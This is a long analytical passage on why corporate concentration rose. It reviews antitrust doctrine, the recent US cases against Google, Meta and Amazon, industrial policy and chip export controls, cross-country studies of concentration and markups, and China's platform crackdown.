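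Germany's 2021 reform, which predates the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), lets the national cartel office name companies of "paramount significance" across markets and then ban specific practices. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which cuts out one round of litigation. By the end of 2024 the office had named Google's parent, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Since the DMA took effect, the German law has mattered mainly for conduct that the DMA doesn't cover.

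Authorities have also acquired new skills. By 2023, according to the OECD, at least half of its members' competition authorities had a chief data officer and about 40% had a specialised data unit. The CMA's unit employs data scientists and engineers, who can check a company's account of how its ranking system works. Authorities in the 1980s had far less need of such staff, so today's authorities may have less expertise relative to what they need, even though they have more of it overall.

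Britain's 2024 law depends more on staff than the DMA does, because the CMA has to investigate each company before giving it strategic market status, then write and consult on rules for that company. In October 2025, before it turned to Microsoft, the CMA gave the status to Google in search and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms. Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk since getting powers*, found through a freedom of information request that the unit responsible had lost 16% of its staff since the law's main powers began in early 2025. A company the CMA has not yet investigated has no special duties, so any investigation delayed by a lack of staff leaves the market unchanged.

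## Competition law and industrial policy as government choices

An agency may leave a dominant company alone because it has too few lawyers, or because the officials and judges in charge don't object to what the company does. The two cases look much the same from outside. Huws's phrase "dwindling power" describes an agency that cannot act. The explanation most easily confused with hers is that governments kept their powers and chose not to use them, or used them to build up large firms.

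### The consumer welfare standard

Until the 1970s, American officials treated concentration as a danger in itself. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) describes the 1968 merger guidelines, under which a firm with 15% of a market could not buy one with 1% if the four largest firms held 75%. Such a merger adds only 30 points to the HHI (2 × 15 × 1). Officials now presume a merger illegal only if it adds more than 100 points.

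Economists and lawyers of the Chicago School thought that rules like these protected inefficient firms. Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the law should pursue only "consumer welfare", by which, Hovenkamp (2021) explains, he meant the welfare of society as a whole, including the owners of companies. On this view, a merger is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do.

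The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose a product costs £10 to make and sells for £10, and buyers buy 20 − p units at a price of £p, so they buy 10. Two makers merge, which cuts the unit cost to £8 but lets them raise the price to £11, so buyers now buy 9. Buyers lose £9.50, which is an extra £1 on each of the nine units plus 50p of benefit lost on the unit they no longer buy. The merged firm makes £3 on each unit, or £27. The merger passes Bork's test, because society is £17.50 better off, but fails a test that counts only buyers.

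American courts and agencies mostly use the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on buyers. They look mainly for higher prices and lower output, though poorer quality and slower innovation also count in principle. Harm to a small rival does not count on its own, and neither does a company's political influence.

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard say that a single measurable goal makes the law predictable, stops officials from punishing companies they dislike, and keeps weaker firms from using the courts to escape competitors with lower prices. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Consumer Welfare & the Rule of Law* warns against returning to a "big-is-bad" era and against asking competition law to fix low wages and inequality. Hovenkamp (2026) strongly favours an economic approach, yet agrees with its critics that several problems now undermine enforcement.

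Lina Khan made the best-known criticism in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), written while she was a law student. She argued that focusing on current prices misses how a platform gains power. Amazon had kept prices low and grown enormously, so it looked harmless by the usual measure. But it also ran the marketplace where its competitors sold their goods, and could use what it learned about them to compete against them.

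Khan's main legal criticism was of the rule on predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive out a rival. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required proof that the seller is likely to recover its losses later. Judges have usually doubted this, because higher prices should attract new competitors. Khan replied that a platform can recover the money elsewhere, for example through the fees it charges sellers, and that investors may fund its losses for years. Her main example was Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, which agreed to sell itself to Amazon in 2010 after Amazon had cut nappy prices by up to 30%.

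The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, a reply from a free-market think tank, disputes the example, arguing that Amazon's prices were not predatory, that shoppers benefited, and that new competition emerged in online nappy sales afterwards. If that is right, Amazon could not have recovered its losses through nappy sales. But this doesn't fully answer Khan, who thought Amazon could recover them through other parts of its business.

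Khan proposed either returning to older antitrust principles or treating dominant platforms like railways, with a duty to serve everyone on fair terms. A court could partly return to the older principles without giving up consumer welfare as the test, because the 1993 rule sets what a plaintiff must prove, and a low price today can hurt buyers in the long run.

### Who weakened American enforcement

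The shift in theory came with a sharp fall in cases against large firms. Lancieri and colleagues cite counts showing that the Justice Department brought at least 221 cases over monopolies, exclusion of rivals and restrictive supply contracts between 1955 and 1979, about nine a year, but only 22 between 1980 and 1997, just over one a year. Cases against Fortune 500 companies fell from 21 a year to six. Criminal cases, mostly over price-fixing and often against smaller firms, nearly tripled.

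The timing suggests that a lack of money did not originally cause the drop in the Justice Department's civil antitrust cases. One study dates the drop to 1972, but the Antitrust Division's funding nearly tripled between 1973 and 1979. The comparison is imperfect because cases may have become more expensive, and the huge suits against IBM and AT&T took up much of the staff's time.

Lancieri and colleagues find no sign that voters wanted weaker enforcement. The share of Americans who thought a few large companies held too much power rose from 53% in 1959 to 76% in 1981. Almost no winning presidential candidate promised to relax antitrust law. Congress mostly passed stronger laws, and advisers in the Reagan administration hesitated to ask it for a weaker merger law because they expected to lose.

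The changes came instead from officials and judges whom voters rarely noticed. Senate hearings for antitrust officials averaged 84 minutes under President Nixon and 26 under President Obama, and fewer of the later hearings included serious discussion of antitrust. In a dataset of 262 Supreme Court antitrust decisions since the early 1950s, Justice David Souter voted against enforcement in 20 of 23 cases, although he had told senators that the law should protect small business.

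The Supreme Court has probably kept becoming stricter towards antitrust enforcers since the 1990s. Most of the justices have voted against enforcement more than 70% of the time in that period. Weak cases could explain a run of defeats, but Lancieri and colleagues point out that once a court becomes stricter, plaintiffs should drop their weaker cases and win about half of the rest. The voting figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which votes were "against enforcement".

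The Robinson-Patman Act is the clearest case of officials not using a power they had. The 1936 law restricts suppliers from charging large buyers less than small ones. The FTC issued 758 orders under it between 1960 and 1972, then almost stopped, though Congress rejected several proposals to repeal it. Court rulings had made cases harder to win, but the agency's leaders also disliked the law. The FTC brought about one case every three years between 1981 and 2000, then none until December 2024.

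Lancieri and colleagues think appointed officials and judges moved in this direction for forty years because big business promoted Chicago ideas for its own benefit. Oil prices and foreign competition squeezed profits in the 1970s, and companies began spending much more on elections and lobbying. Before the mid-1970s, most heads of the antitrust agencies went on to other government jobs or left the field. Since then, almost two-thirds have gone to large companies or to law firms that defend them. A partner at a leading law firm earned about twice as much as the FTC's chair in the 1960s and earns about ten times as much today.

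They admit they have no direct evidence that lobbying reduced enforcement. The closest evidence is a study of 370 large mergers, in which buyers that had increased their lobbying beforehand were more likely to get a favourable decision. Those companies may have differed in other ways, such as having better lawyers. They have a stronger argument against the rival explanation that officials followed the best expert advice, because economists had moved beyond the simple Chicago models by the 1990s and the law mostly had not. But judges follow precedent, so some delay would be normal even without any business influence.

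The legal scholar Baker agrees that big business gained more than any comparably broad group, but doubts that it captured the agencies. He prefers a "settlement" theory, in which competition rules rest on a wide political bargain that can shift without one side taking control. Fox, another antitrust scholar, praises the evidence of business influence but disputes the suggestion that judges and regulators misled the Senate. A nominee can sincerely support antitrust law and still think most cases are bad.

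Reducing the government's capacity to enforce antitrust law was also a policy proposal in this period. In December 1980 Richard Posner, later a judge, and the economist George Stigler sent Reagan's transition team a memo, "Throttling Back on Antitrust", advising it to weaken enforcement through appointments and smaller budgets, without asking Congress to change the law. Lancieri and colleagues are not sure that the memo influenced anyone, but the FTC lost almost half its staff over the 1980s.

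### The suits against Google, Meta and Amazon

American enforcers have returned to large cases since 2020, which makes it possible to ask what stops a government that does want to act.

| Case | Claim | Ruling | Remedy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search (filed 2020) | Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine, which shut out rivals | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | No sale of the Chrome browser and no ban on payments; limits on exclusive deals, some data sharing | Both sides have appealed |
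| Google, advertising (filed 2023) | Google made publishers use its ad server to reach its ad exchange | Illegal monopoly, April 2025 | No sale; six years of duties to work with rivals' products | Justice Department has left room to appeal |
| Meta (filed 2020) | Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly | No monopoly, November 2025 | None | FTC appealed in January 2026 |
| Amazon (filed 2023) | Amazon penalises sellers who charge less elsewhere and pushes them to use its warehouses | None yet | None yet | Trial scheduled for February 2027 |

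In the search case, the Justice Department proved its claim against Google, one of the world's richest companies, so it had the capacity to win. Judge Amit Mehta then declined to ban Google's payments to partners, which brought Apple about $20 billion in 2022, citing the harm a ban would do to Apple and other partners and the new competition from AI. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, finds both reasons unpersuasive and notes that Apple, Samsung and Verizon could manage without the money. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government.

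Slow courts helped Google. Nearly five years passed between the suit and the remedy, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. Both sides then asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government asked the court in its brief to keep the verdict and end the payments. Google says it won by offering a better product. A ban on the payments might change less than the government hopes, because most people in the search experiment preferred Google, and Apple could keep choosing it without being paid.

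The advertising case is about the tools publishers use to sell ad space on their websites. An ad server manages the space, and an ad exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owned the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX, and Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had used publishers' need for AdX to force DFP on them. The Justice Department asked her to order Google to sell AdX, arguing that rules on Google's conduct would turn officials into "ad tech bureaucrats" who had to supervise the market indefinitely.

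The judge refused to order a sale in September 2026. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, lists her reasons: a sale would be complicated, no buyer had committed, AI might disrupt the market, and courts do not normally order sales in cases about tying two products. According to Digiday, she had also worried during the trial that appeals would delay a sale for years. Instead of a sale, Google must let rival exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX, and its main buying tool for advertisers may not favour its own exchange. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted.

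The limit in this case was largely the judge's discretion. Vaheesan points out that the Supreme Court has called divestiture, an order to sell part of a business, the "most effective" antitrust remedy, so she could have ordered it. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission looked at the same conduct and said that only a sale would solve the problem. But the Commission had not forced one by then either. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents the result as a success, although the department's lawyers had told the judge that only a sale would be enough.

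The FTC lost its case against Meta because it had to show that Meta still held a monopoly, and by 2025 TikTok had become a serious competitor. It would have been easier to block the Instagram purchase in 2012, when officials reviewed the deal and allowed it. They had the power to stop it, so allowing it was a choice, though few people then knew how valuable Instagram would become.

The Amazon case began while Khan chaired the FTC, but the complaint does not depend on her theory of below-cost pricing. The FTC says that Amazon's practices make shoppers pay more, on Amazon and on other sites, which is an ordinary consumer welfare claim. Khan was willing to bring a different kind of case, but the judges hearing it would have been bound by existing precedents.

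Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three attempts to break up a large technology company have failed, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead. The presidents of this period seem to have been willing to act. Trump's first administration sued Google over search, Biden's won the verdict, and Trump's second asked for a break-up. But judges are also part of government, and they used their powers cautiously. If "government" means every branch, the results are partly a choice, though they feel more like a lack of capacity to an enforcer who has won a verdict and cannot get the remedy.

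### How governments help large firms

While one part of the American government sued large technology companies, others helped them grow. Congress set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022, and in August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Subsidies can reduce concentration. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so a stronger Intel would make that market more competitive. But TSMC also received up to $6.6 billion to build in Arizona, which moves some production to the United States without adding a competitor.

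More than thirty American states give tax breaks to data centres, much like the governments Huws described competing for car factories. These breaks mostly reward construction, so the companies that build the most, especially the hyperscalers, gain the most.

Permit rules can also favour large firms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up approvals for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt, the smallest data centre that qualifies costs roughly $3.8 billion. The threshold is administratively reasonable because smaller data centres are quicker to approve anyway, but the benefit still goes to firms that can spend billions.

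The government is also a large customer. In the same month, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Buying from four developers keeps more competitors in business than buying from one, though all four were already among the leaders.

The administration has tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on small developers, who can't afford fifty compliance teams. On competition grounds, this is a fair argument for replacing the states' rules with one national law, but the order didn't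 create one.

The White House obtained promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

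The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks embarrassment more than a penalty. They address safety, not market power. A small developer that has not signed has no new costs, so the accord doesn't currently make it harder to enter the market. That could change if officials later made the standards compulsory, because an outside audit costs a small firm a larger share of its revenue, and the companies that signed first would have had the best chance to shape the rules.

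### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the best evidence that it can still make the largest technology companies accept large costs. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Unlike in an antitrust case, officials did not have to define a market or wait five years for a verdict. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

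Chinese chipmakers gained more than half of their home market while Nvidia was losing access to it, so the export controls helped create rivals. Elsewhere, Nvidia's customers still have few alternatives. The controls were meant to slow China's development of AI, not to weaken Nvidia.

Nvidia also managed to change the policy. After its chief executive lobbied the White House, the administration agreed in August 2025 to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December it said it would allow a stronger chip, the H200, for 25%. Taking a share of the revenue gives the government a financial reason to want more sales. The administration may have freely decided that the money and the influence over Chinese buyers were worth the risk, or Nvidia may have become too important to refuse.

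### State platform capitalism

Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler use the term "state platform capitalism" to explain why governments help companies they also distrust. A platform sets the terms on which people trade, pay and communicate, often in many countries, so a government with influence over the platform gains power beyond its borders. In return, the company gets contracts, subsidies and protection from foreign regulators. They see the United States and China as the two main centres of this system, and they treat disputes between governments and their own platforms as minor compared with their shared interest.

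One example is LOGINK, a Chinese platform that manages shipping data for ports. American officials fear that China could use it to watch or disrupt trade, though they do not allege that it has. The fear makes sense only if a platform can be a tool of its home government, and American officials presumably think about their own platforms in a similar way.

The TikTok law supports Rolf and Schindler's account more directly. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and after several delays a group of mainly American investors took control in January 2026. So the American government can force the sale of a huge platform when Congress decides to. It did this to a foreign competitor of Meta and Google, while American courts would not make Google sell an ad exchange. A ban would have removed the competitor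 that helped Meta win its case against the FTC.

The theory explains the Google suits less well. A government that mainly wanted strong national platforms would be unlikely to ask a court to split one up, yet two administrations did. Rolf and Schindler could answer that Google kept both Chrome and AdX, but judges made those decisions, and there is no sign that foreign policy influenced them. The theory also fits the European Union poorly, since most of the gatekeepers the EU regulates are American and it has few large platforms of its own to promote.

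### Free choices and dependent ones

The chip controls and the TikTok law are strong evidence that the American government has not simply become too weak to control technology companies. They are weaker evidence that it could restrain a dominant company at home. Stopping Nvidia's sales to China did not interrupt any service Americans used, and TikTok's sale kept the app running, whereas restraining Microsoft or Amazon could disrupt cloud services that the government itself relies on.

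Cioffi, Kenney and Zysman (2022), in *Platform power and regulatory politics*, combine government choice and government weakness as explanations. They attribute platforms' power partly to governments' choice to remain "largely passive". They also describe companies growing faster than governments could regulate them, then using their political influence to protect their gains. On this account, inaction in the early 2000s was a relatively free choice, but each year of delay made it harder to act.

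What a government does when its preferences change should show whether it had chosen not to act or had been unable to. If inaction was a free choice, a new government with different aims should be able to reverse it without great difficulty. American enforcers became more willing to act after 2020 and won two verdicts against Google, which suggests that much of the earlier inaction was a choice. But judges appointed by earlier presidents and precedents dating back to the 1970s have so far kept them from obtaining a break-up. Congress could change the law on remedies, as it did for TikTok, but American technology companies would lobby against it much harder than ByteDance's domestic rivals ever did.

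## Comparisons across a century, between countries and between industries

American judges' reluctance to break up Google may help to explain why concentration lasts, but not how it arose. To separate the possible causes, economists compare periods, countries and industries where some causes were present and others were not. These comparisons also test Huws's argument, which implies that concentration rises after governments lose capacity and is higher where states or rules are weak. Most of the comparisons cover whole economies, because there are too few digital platforms to compare statistically.

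### A century of American companies

The US tax authority has published tables of companies grouped by size since 1918. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) transcribed a hundred years of these tables and estimated the share of assets and sales held by the largest 1% of corporations. Their share of all corporate assets rose from 70% in 1931 to 97% in 2018. Their share of sales, which the tables cover only from 1959, rose from 60% to 80%.

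| Sector | Top 1%'s share of assets, 1930s | 1970s | 2010s | Rise to the 1970s | Rise since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% | 13 points | 12 points |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% | 18 | 10 |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% | 24 | 15 |
| Utilities and transport | 82% | 95% | 97% | 13 | 2 |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% | 11 | 30 |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% | 5 | 32 |

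Weaker governments cannot explain a rise that was already half complete when governments began to weaken in the mid-1970s. In manufacturing, the share rose from 70% in the 1950s to 85% in the 1970s, while American merger policy was at its strictest. The rise in services and retail fits Huws's dates much better, but computers spread through those sectors in the same decades.

The equal rises for all corporations are a little misleading, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The other 99% of corporations saw their share of assets fall by nearly half, from 28% in the 1930s to 15% in the 1970s, and then by four-fifths, to 3% in the 2010s.

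A bigger difficulty is that these figures measure company size, not market power. The top 1% contained about 4,600 corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010, which is a long way from monopoly. The tables also assign all of a company to its main industry, so buying unrelated businesses could raise the top share without making any market more concentrated. Such purchases were common in the 1960s, partly because the authorities were blocking purchases of competitors. Kwon and colleagues mention a separate calculation using census data on narrower manufacturing industries, where the average share of the four largest firms hardly changed between 1963 and 1982. The century-long series is therefore strong evidence that capital was concentrating long before deregulation, but much weaker evidence about concentration within markets. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power or competition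 policy.

BFI's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a University of Chicago briefing, summarises an earlier version of the study that did look for causes. Concentration rose most in industries and periods with heavy spending on research and information technology, and it was higher where fixed costs were higher. Industries that became more concentrated also increased their output faster, whereas firms using new monopoly power would be expected to restrict it. Trade could not explain the pattern, because it did not expand in the first half of the twentieth century, when manufacturing was becoming more concentrated.

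Concentration had no significant relationship with the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department filed or with its Antitrust Division's budget. This counts against weak enforcement as the main cause over the century, but both measures are crude. A count of cases gives a local price-fixing ring the same weight as the suit that broke up AT&T, and neither measure reflects changes in the proof judges require. Wollmann found a clear effect of weaker oversight in one group of small mergers, an effect that a national average could easily hide.

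### The same rise in other countries

If American policy had caused the American trend, countries with different policies should have had different trends. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) compiles similar records for ten other market economies. In the United States, Germany, Austria, France, Switzerland and Denmark, the largest 1% of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s.

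According to Ma and colleagues' 2024 draft, the top 1% of German firms had about 40% of sales in the 1920s, 60% by the 1970s and 70% by the 2010s. In South Korea, where the state directed industrial investment for decades, the hundred largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing sales rose from about 20% in the early 1970s to 45% in the early 2010s. Concentration can evidently rise quickly under a strong state, and the South Korean state promoted its largest companies.

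By contrast, the largest 1% of employers had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century, except in retail and wholesale trade, where their share grew. Ma and colleagues infer that large firms often grew without hiring proportionally more workers, and suggest automation as one reason. This fits a technological explanation better than one based on mergers alone, since a company that buys a rival usually takes on its staff too.

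Ma and colleagues conclude that the rise was not a temporary result of changes in regulation. But they chose countries that left most production to markets, so they cannot tell what happens under very weak states. Their records also rank firms by sales in some countries and by income or capital in others.

### American and European regulators

A narrower comparison suggests a larger role for governments. In *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets* (2018), Gutiérrez and Philippon found that concentration and profit margins rose in the United States from about 2000 but not in Europe. Both places had access to the same technology, so they looked to regulation to explain the difference.

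Their explanation starts with politicians designing a regulator. The politicians choose a number θ, which is the weight the regulator will give to their wishes, including their wish to help a favoured industry. At θ = 0 it considers only consumers. In the simplest version, a national regulator lets the favoured industry charge a fraction θ above its costs, so θ = 0.2 allows a markup of 20%. Now suppose two countries share a regulator and one of them gains influence over it. The ratio of price to cost becomes

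favoured country's industry: (1 + θ)/(1 − θ/2)

other country's industry: (1 − θ)/(1 − θ/2)

With θ still at 0.2, the favoured industry charges 33% above cost because foreigners now pay part of the bill, while the regulator holds prices in the other country's industry 11% below cost. French politicians might enjoy influencing a European regulator, but they have more to fear from German politicians doing so. Both countries therefore agree to a smaller θ than either would choose at home.

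The evidence on independence partly supports Gutiérrez and Philippon. The OECD's 2013 indicators gave the European Commission's competition department the best possible score for freedom from government interference, ahead of the American agencies. But another index, by Anu Bradford and Adam Chilton, puts EU law below American law because it gives less weight to merger control and more to the defences open to companies. Enforcement differed more clearly. Gutiérrez and Philippon counted only one Justice Department case over abuse of a dominant position since 2000, while the Commission's activity had held steady or increased. Their count predates the American suits against Google.

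French mobile phones are their most vivid example. Three companies shared the market until a fourth, Free, got a licence in 2011 and offered unlimited calls and data for €20 a month, when customers had been paying €45 to €65. Its rivals matched the price within six months. French communication services went from 15% more expensive than American ones to 25% cheaper in about three years. In air travel, the EU removed barriers that had held back low-cost airlines, while the American authorities allowed a series of large mergers.

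Gutiérrez and Philippon also tested a wider group of industries, including electricity, transport, post and professional services. They compared changes in prices, adjusted for wages and productivity, with changes in an OECD index of barriers to competition. A country that cut its index from 2 to 1.5 could expect markups about 6.5% lower four years later, relative to the United States. The index misses some important changes. For example, it did not register Free's arrival because French law had formally allowed new entrants all along.

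These results complicate Huws's account of deregulation. She treats the European directives that opened utilities to private companies as part of the state's retreat. But in many of these industries, a strong European regulator helped remove national rules, which exposed protected firms to competition. Having fewer rules and having a weaker regulator can have opposite effects on prices.

### How to count European firms

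Whether concentration stayed flat in Europe depends on how researchers count companies that belong to the same group. Suppose an industry has ten companies with 10% of sales each, and one parent owns three of them. The four largest firms' share of sales is 40% if researchers count each company separately, but 60% (30 + 10 + 10 + 10) if they count the three as one.

Bajgar, Berlingieri and colleagues (2019), in *Industry Concentration in Europe and North America*, traced the ownership of 2.8 million firms so that they could count firms in the same business group together. Between 2000 and 2014, the share of the eight largest groups in the average industry rose from 21.5% to 25.1% in Europe and from 30.3% to 38.4% in North America. About three-quarters of industries became more concentrated in each region. Bajgar and colleagues warn that the North American rise might look larger because of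 differences in data coverage.

Later work also finds that concentration rose in Europe. *Industry concentration in Europe*, an OECD study of fifteen countries, defined industries more narrowly and took into account whether firms in each one compete nationally, across Europe or worldwide. On that basis, the four largest firms' average share rose from 26% in 2000 to more than 31% in 2019. In *Concentration and Competition*, Koltay, Lorincz and Valletti found a moderate rise in average concentration and a considerable rise in the proportion of highly concentrated industries.

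By 2020 Gutiérrez and Philippon had retitled their paper *How European Markets Became Free* and weakened its claim. The earlier version had called European markets more competitive than American ones, while the new one claimed that most were at least as competitive. Most studies still find a gap between the two regions, but they find a rise in both, with a smaller one in Europe. Technology could explain the shared rise, and policy some of the difference.

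Bovin, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting competition in a changing world*, a report by staff of the Commission's competition department, reach a similar conclusion. They attribute most of the European rise to structural changes such as globalisation and investment in software, and suggest that steady enforcement may have kept the rise smaller than in the United States. They were assessing their own employer, which had an interest in that answer. But they also report that average concentration in consumer markets rose by a quarter of a percentage point a year in the EU between 2012 and 2019, while staying about level in the United States, though it remained lower in the EU.

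### Superstar firms and software

Industries within a country can differ in technology while sharing the same courts and much of the same law. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used American census records from 1982 onwards to explain why workers' share of national income was falling. They define "superstars" as the most productive firms in each industry. If globalisation or new technology makes customers more willing or able to choose the best supplier, these firms gain sales from the rest.

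The average share of income paid to workers can fall even if no firm changes the share it pays, because firms that pay a smaller share can grow faster than the others. Suppose an industry has two firms, one paying 40% of its income to workers and the other 70%. If the firms have equal incomes, workers receive 55% of the industry's income. If the first firm grows to 70% of the industry's income, workers receive 49%.

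The census records fit this account. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales rose by an average of 15 percentage points in retail industries, 11 in finance, 5 in manufacturing and 4 in services. The industries where concentration rose most had the largest falls in the labour share, and most of the fall came from sales moving between firms. Those industries also had faster productivity growth, the opposite of what one would expect if protection from competition had made monopolists lazy.

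Census records usually give the value of what a firm sells, so a firm that raises its prices can look more productive than it is. A superstar firm may also win by being better and then use its position to keep others out, and a study that follows industries over thirty years may combine both phases. American industries differ in how strictly the government regulates them, but Autor and colleagues did not test the effect of regulation.

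James Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found that software that companies develop for their own use, such as a retailer's system for tracking stock, accounted for most of the rise in American industry concentration. The four largest firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. A small retailer can buy an ordinary accounting program but not Walmart's logistics system. Custom software is also a fixed cost, which favours larger companies.

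The European evidence is less consistent. The OECD analysis in Bovin and colleagues finds that concentration was higher in industries that invested heavily in their own software, and that this link was stronger than the links with research and patents. It found no significant link between software and markups. Mergers by the leading firms mattered less. An industry where the top four firms' share of merger activity was 10 percentage points higher had a four-firm share only 0.7% higher. Bajgar and colleagues found that digital-intensive industries did not drive the overall European rise in concentration. But companies in all kinds of industries now develop software, so dividing industries into digital and other may miss its effect.

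None of these studies estimates the interaction that the most distinctive version of Huws's argument depends on. The nearest evidence is the OECD analysis, in which investment in software, patents and brands was more strongly linked to concentration in industries more open to international trade. This is consistent with Huws's view that globalisation and technology reinforced each other, but openness to trade is a poor measure of how weak a government is.

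### The dispute over markups

If firms had gained monopoly power, they should be charging more relative to their costs. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimates from the accounts of publicly traded American companies that the average price rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016. This is equivalent to a rise in the Lerner index from 0.17 to 0.38.

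Accounts do not report marginal cost, so the economists inferred it from

markup = θ × sales / variable costs

Here θ is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more of its variable inputs, such as materials and production workers. It is unrelated to the regulator's θ above. Researchers using this method must decide which costs are variable. De Loecker and colleagues mainly used "cost of goods sold", which leaves out most spending on management, marketing and software.

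Suppose a company with sales of £100 spends £70 on production and £15 on overheads. With θ at 0.85, the formula gives a markup of 21%. Later the company automates and advertises more, so it spends £55 on production and £30 on overheads. The markup rises to 55%, although the company still earns £15.

James Traina made this objection in 2018. When he counted management and marketing as variable costs, the markups of listed companies rose only modestly. But treating all overheads as variable is also wrong, because a company does not need a second head office to sell one more unit. The better treatment probably differs between companies, and published accounts do not break down costs in enough detail to determine it for each one.

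De Loecker and colleagues answer that profits also rose, from about 1% of sales to 8%, after allowing for overheads and the cost of capital. If companies had only replaced production costs with overheads, profits would not have risen. Gutiérrez and Philippon, who also allowed for the cost of debt and shares, found a much smaller increase in American markups, of 3.4 percentage points of sales, and an increase of 0.9 points in Europe. Kwon and colleagues found no overall trend in the ratio of profits to sales over the century. The ratio fell from the 1940s until the 1980s and then rose slightly, so a series that begins in 1980 starts near a low point.

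The studies agree more about which firms raised their markups. The median American company's markup did not change, and the increase came from companies whose markups were already high. In Europe, Bovin and colleagues report an average increase of 7% between 2000 and 2019, driven mainly by the top tenth of firms. This could reflect superstar firms growing or dominant firms exploiting their position. A general loss of government control would probably have let ordinary firms raise their prices too.

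### China's platform crackdown

China is a useful test because its government plainly could control companies, yet the country had some of the world's largest platforms, which the government helped create. It has blocked Facebook since 2009, and Google closed its mainland search service in 2010 rather than continue censoring results, which left Chinese companies without their strongest foreign competitors. China has had a general competition law since 2008, but officials rarely used it against internet companies before late 2020.

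Chinese regulators then moved quickly. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. In December they began investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its marketplace and its rivals', and in April 2021 they fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. The case took less than four months, while the American case against Meta took nearly five years to reach a ruling. Later in 2021 they fined the delivery company Meituan, blocked a merger of two game-streaming services backed by Tencent, and told platforms to stop blocking links to one another.

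The officials' figures suggest that Alibaba was already losing ground before the fine. Its share of the fees that the ten main online marketplaces collected fell from 76% in 2016 to 71% in 2019, when the officials put the HHI at 5,350. After the fine, merchants could sell more freely through several platforms, and Pinduoduo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, took many of Alibaba's customers. Most outside estimates put Alibaba below half of Chinese online retail sales by 2023, though they do not measure quite the same market. The ban on exclusive deals probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

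Messaging changed much less, and nearly everyone in China still uses WeChat even though the government told Tencent to open it to rivals' links. Strong network effects would predict this difference, because merchants can list their goods on three marketplaces at once, while a family has little reason to move its conversations to another app.

The crackdown also hurt investment. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and venture capital declined. Lockdowns, a property slump and rising American interest rates also contributed, so the crackdown's share of the damage is uncertain. Besides competition, officials were worried about financial risk, data security and the political influence of rich founders. Investors had to fear decisions that no court would check.

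By July 2023, when regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan, the government was presenting the campaign as nearly over. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met technology executives, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and a week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The government kept its powers but chose to use them less. Neither the rise of the platforms before 2020 nor the later easing seems to reflect a loss of government capacity.

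### Europe's dependence on American platforms

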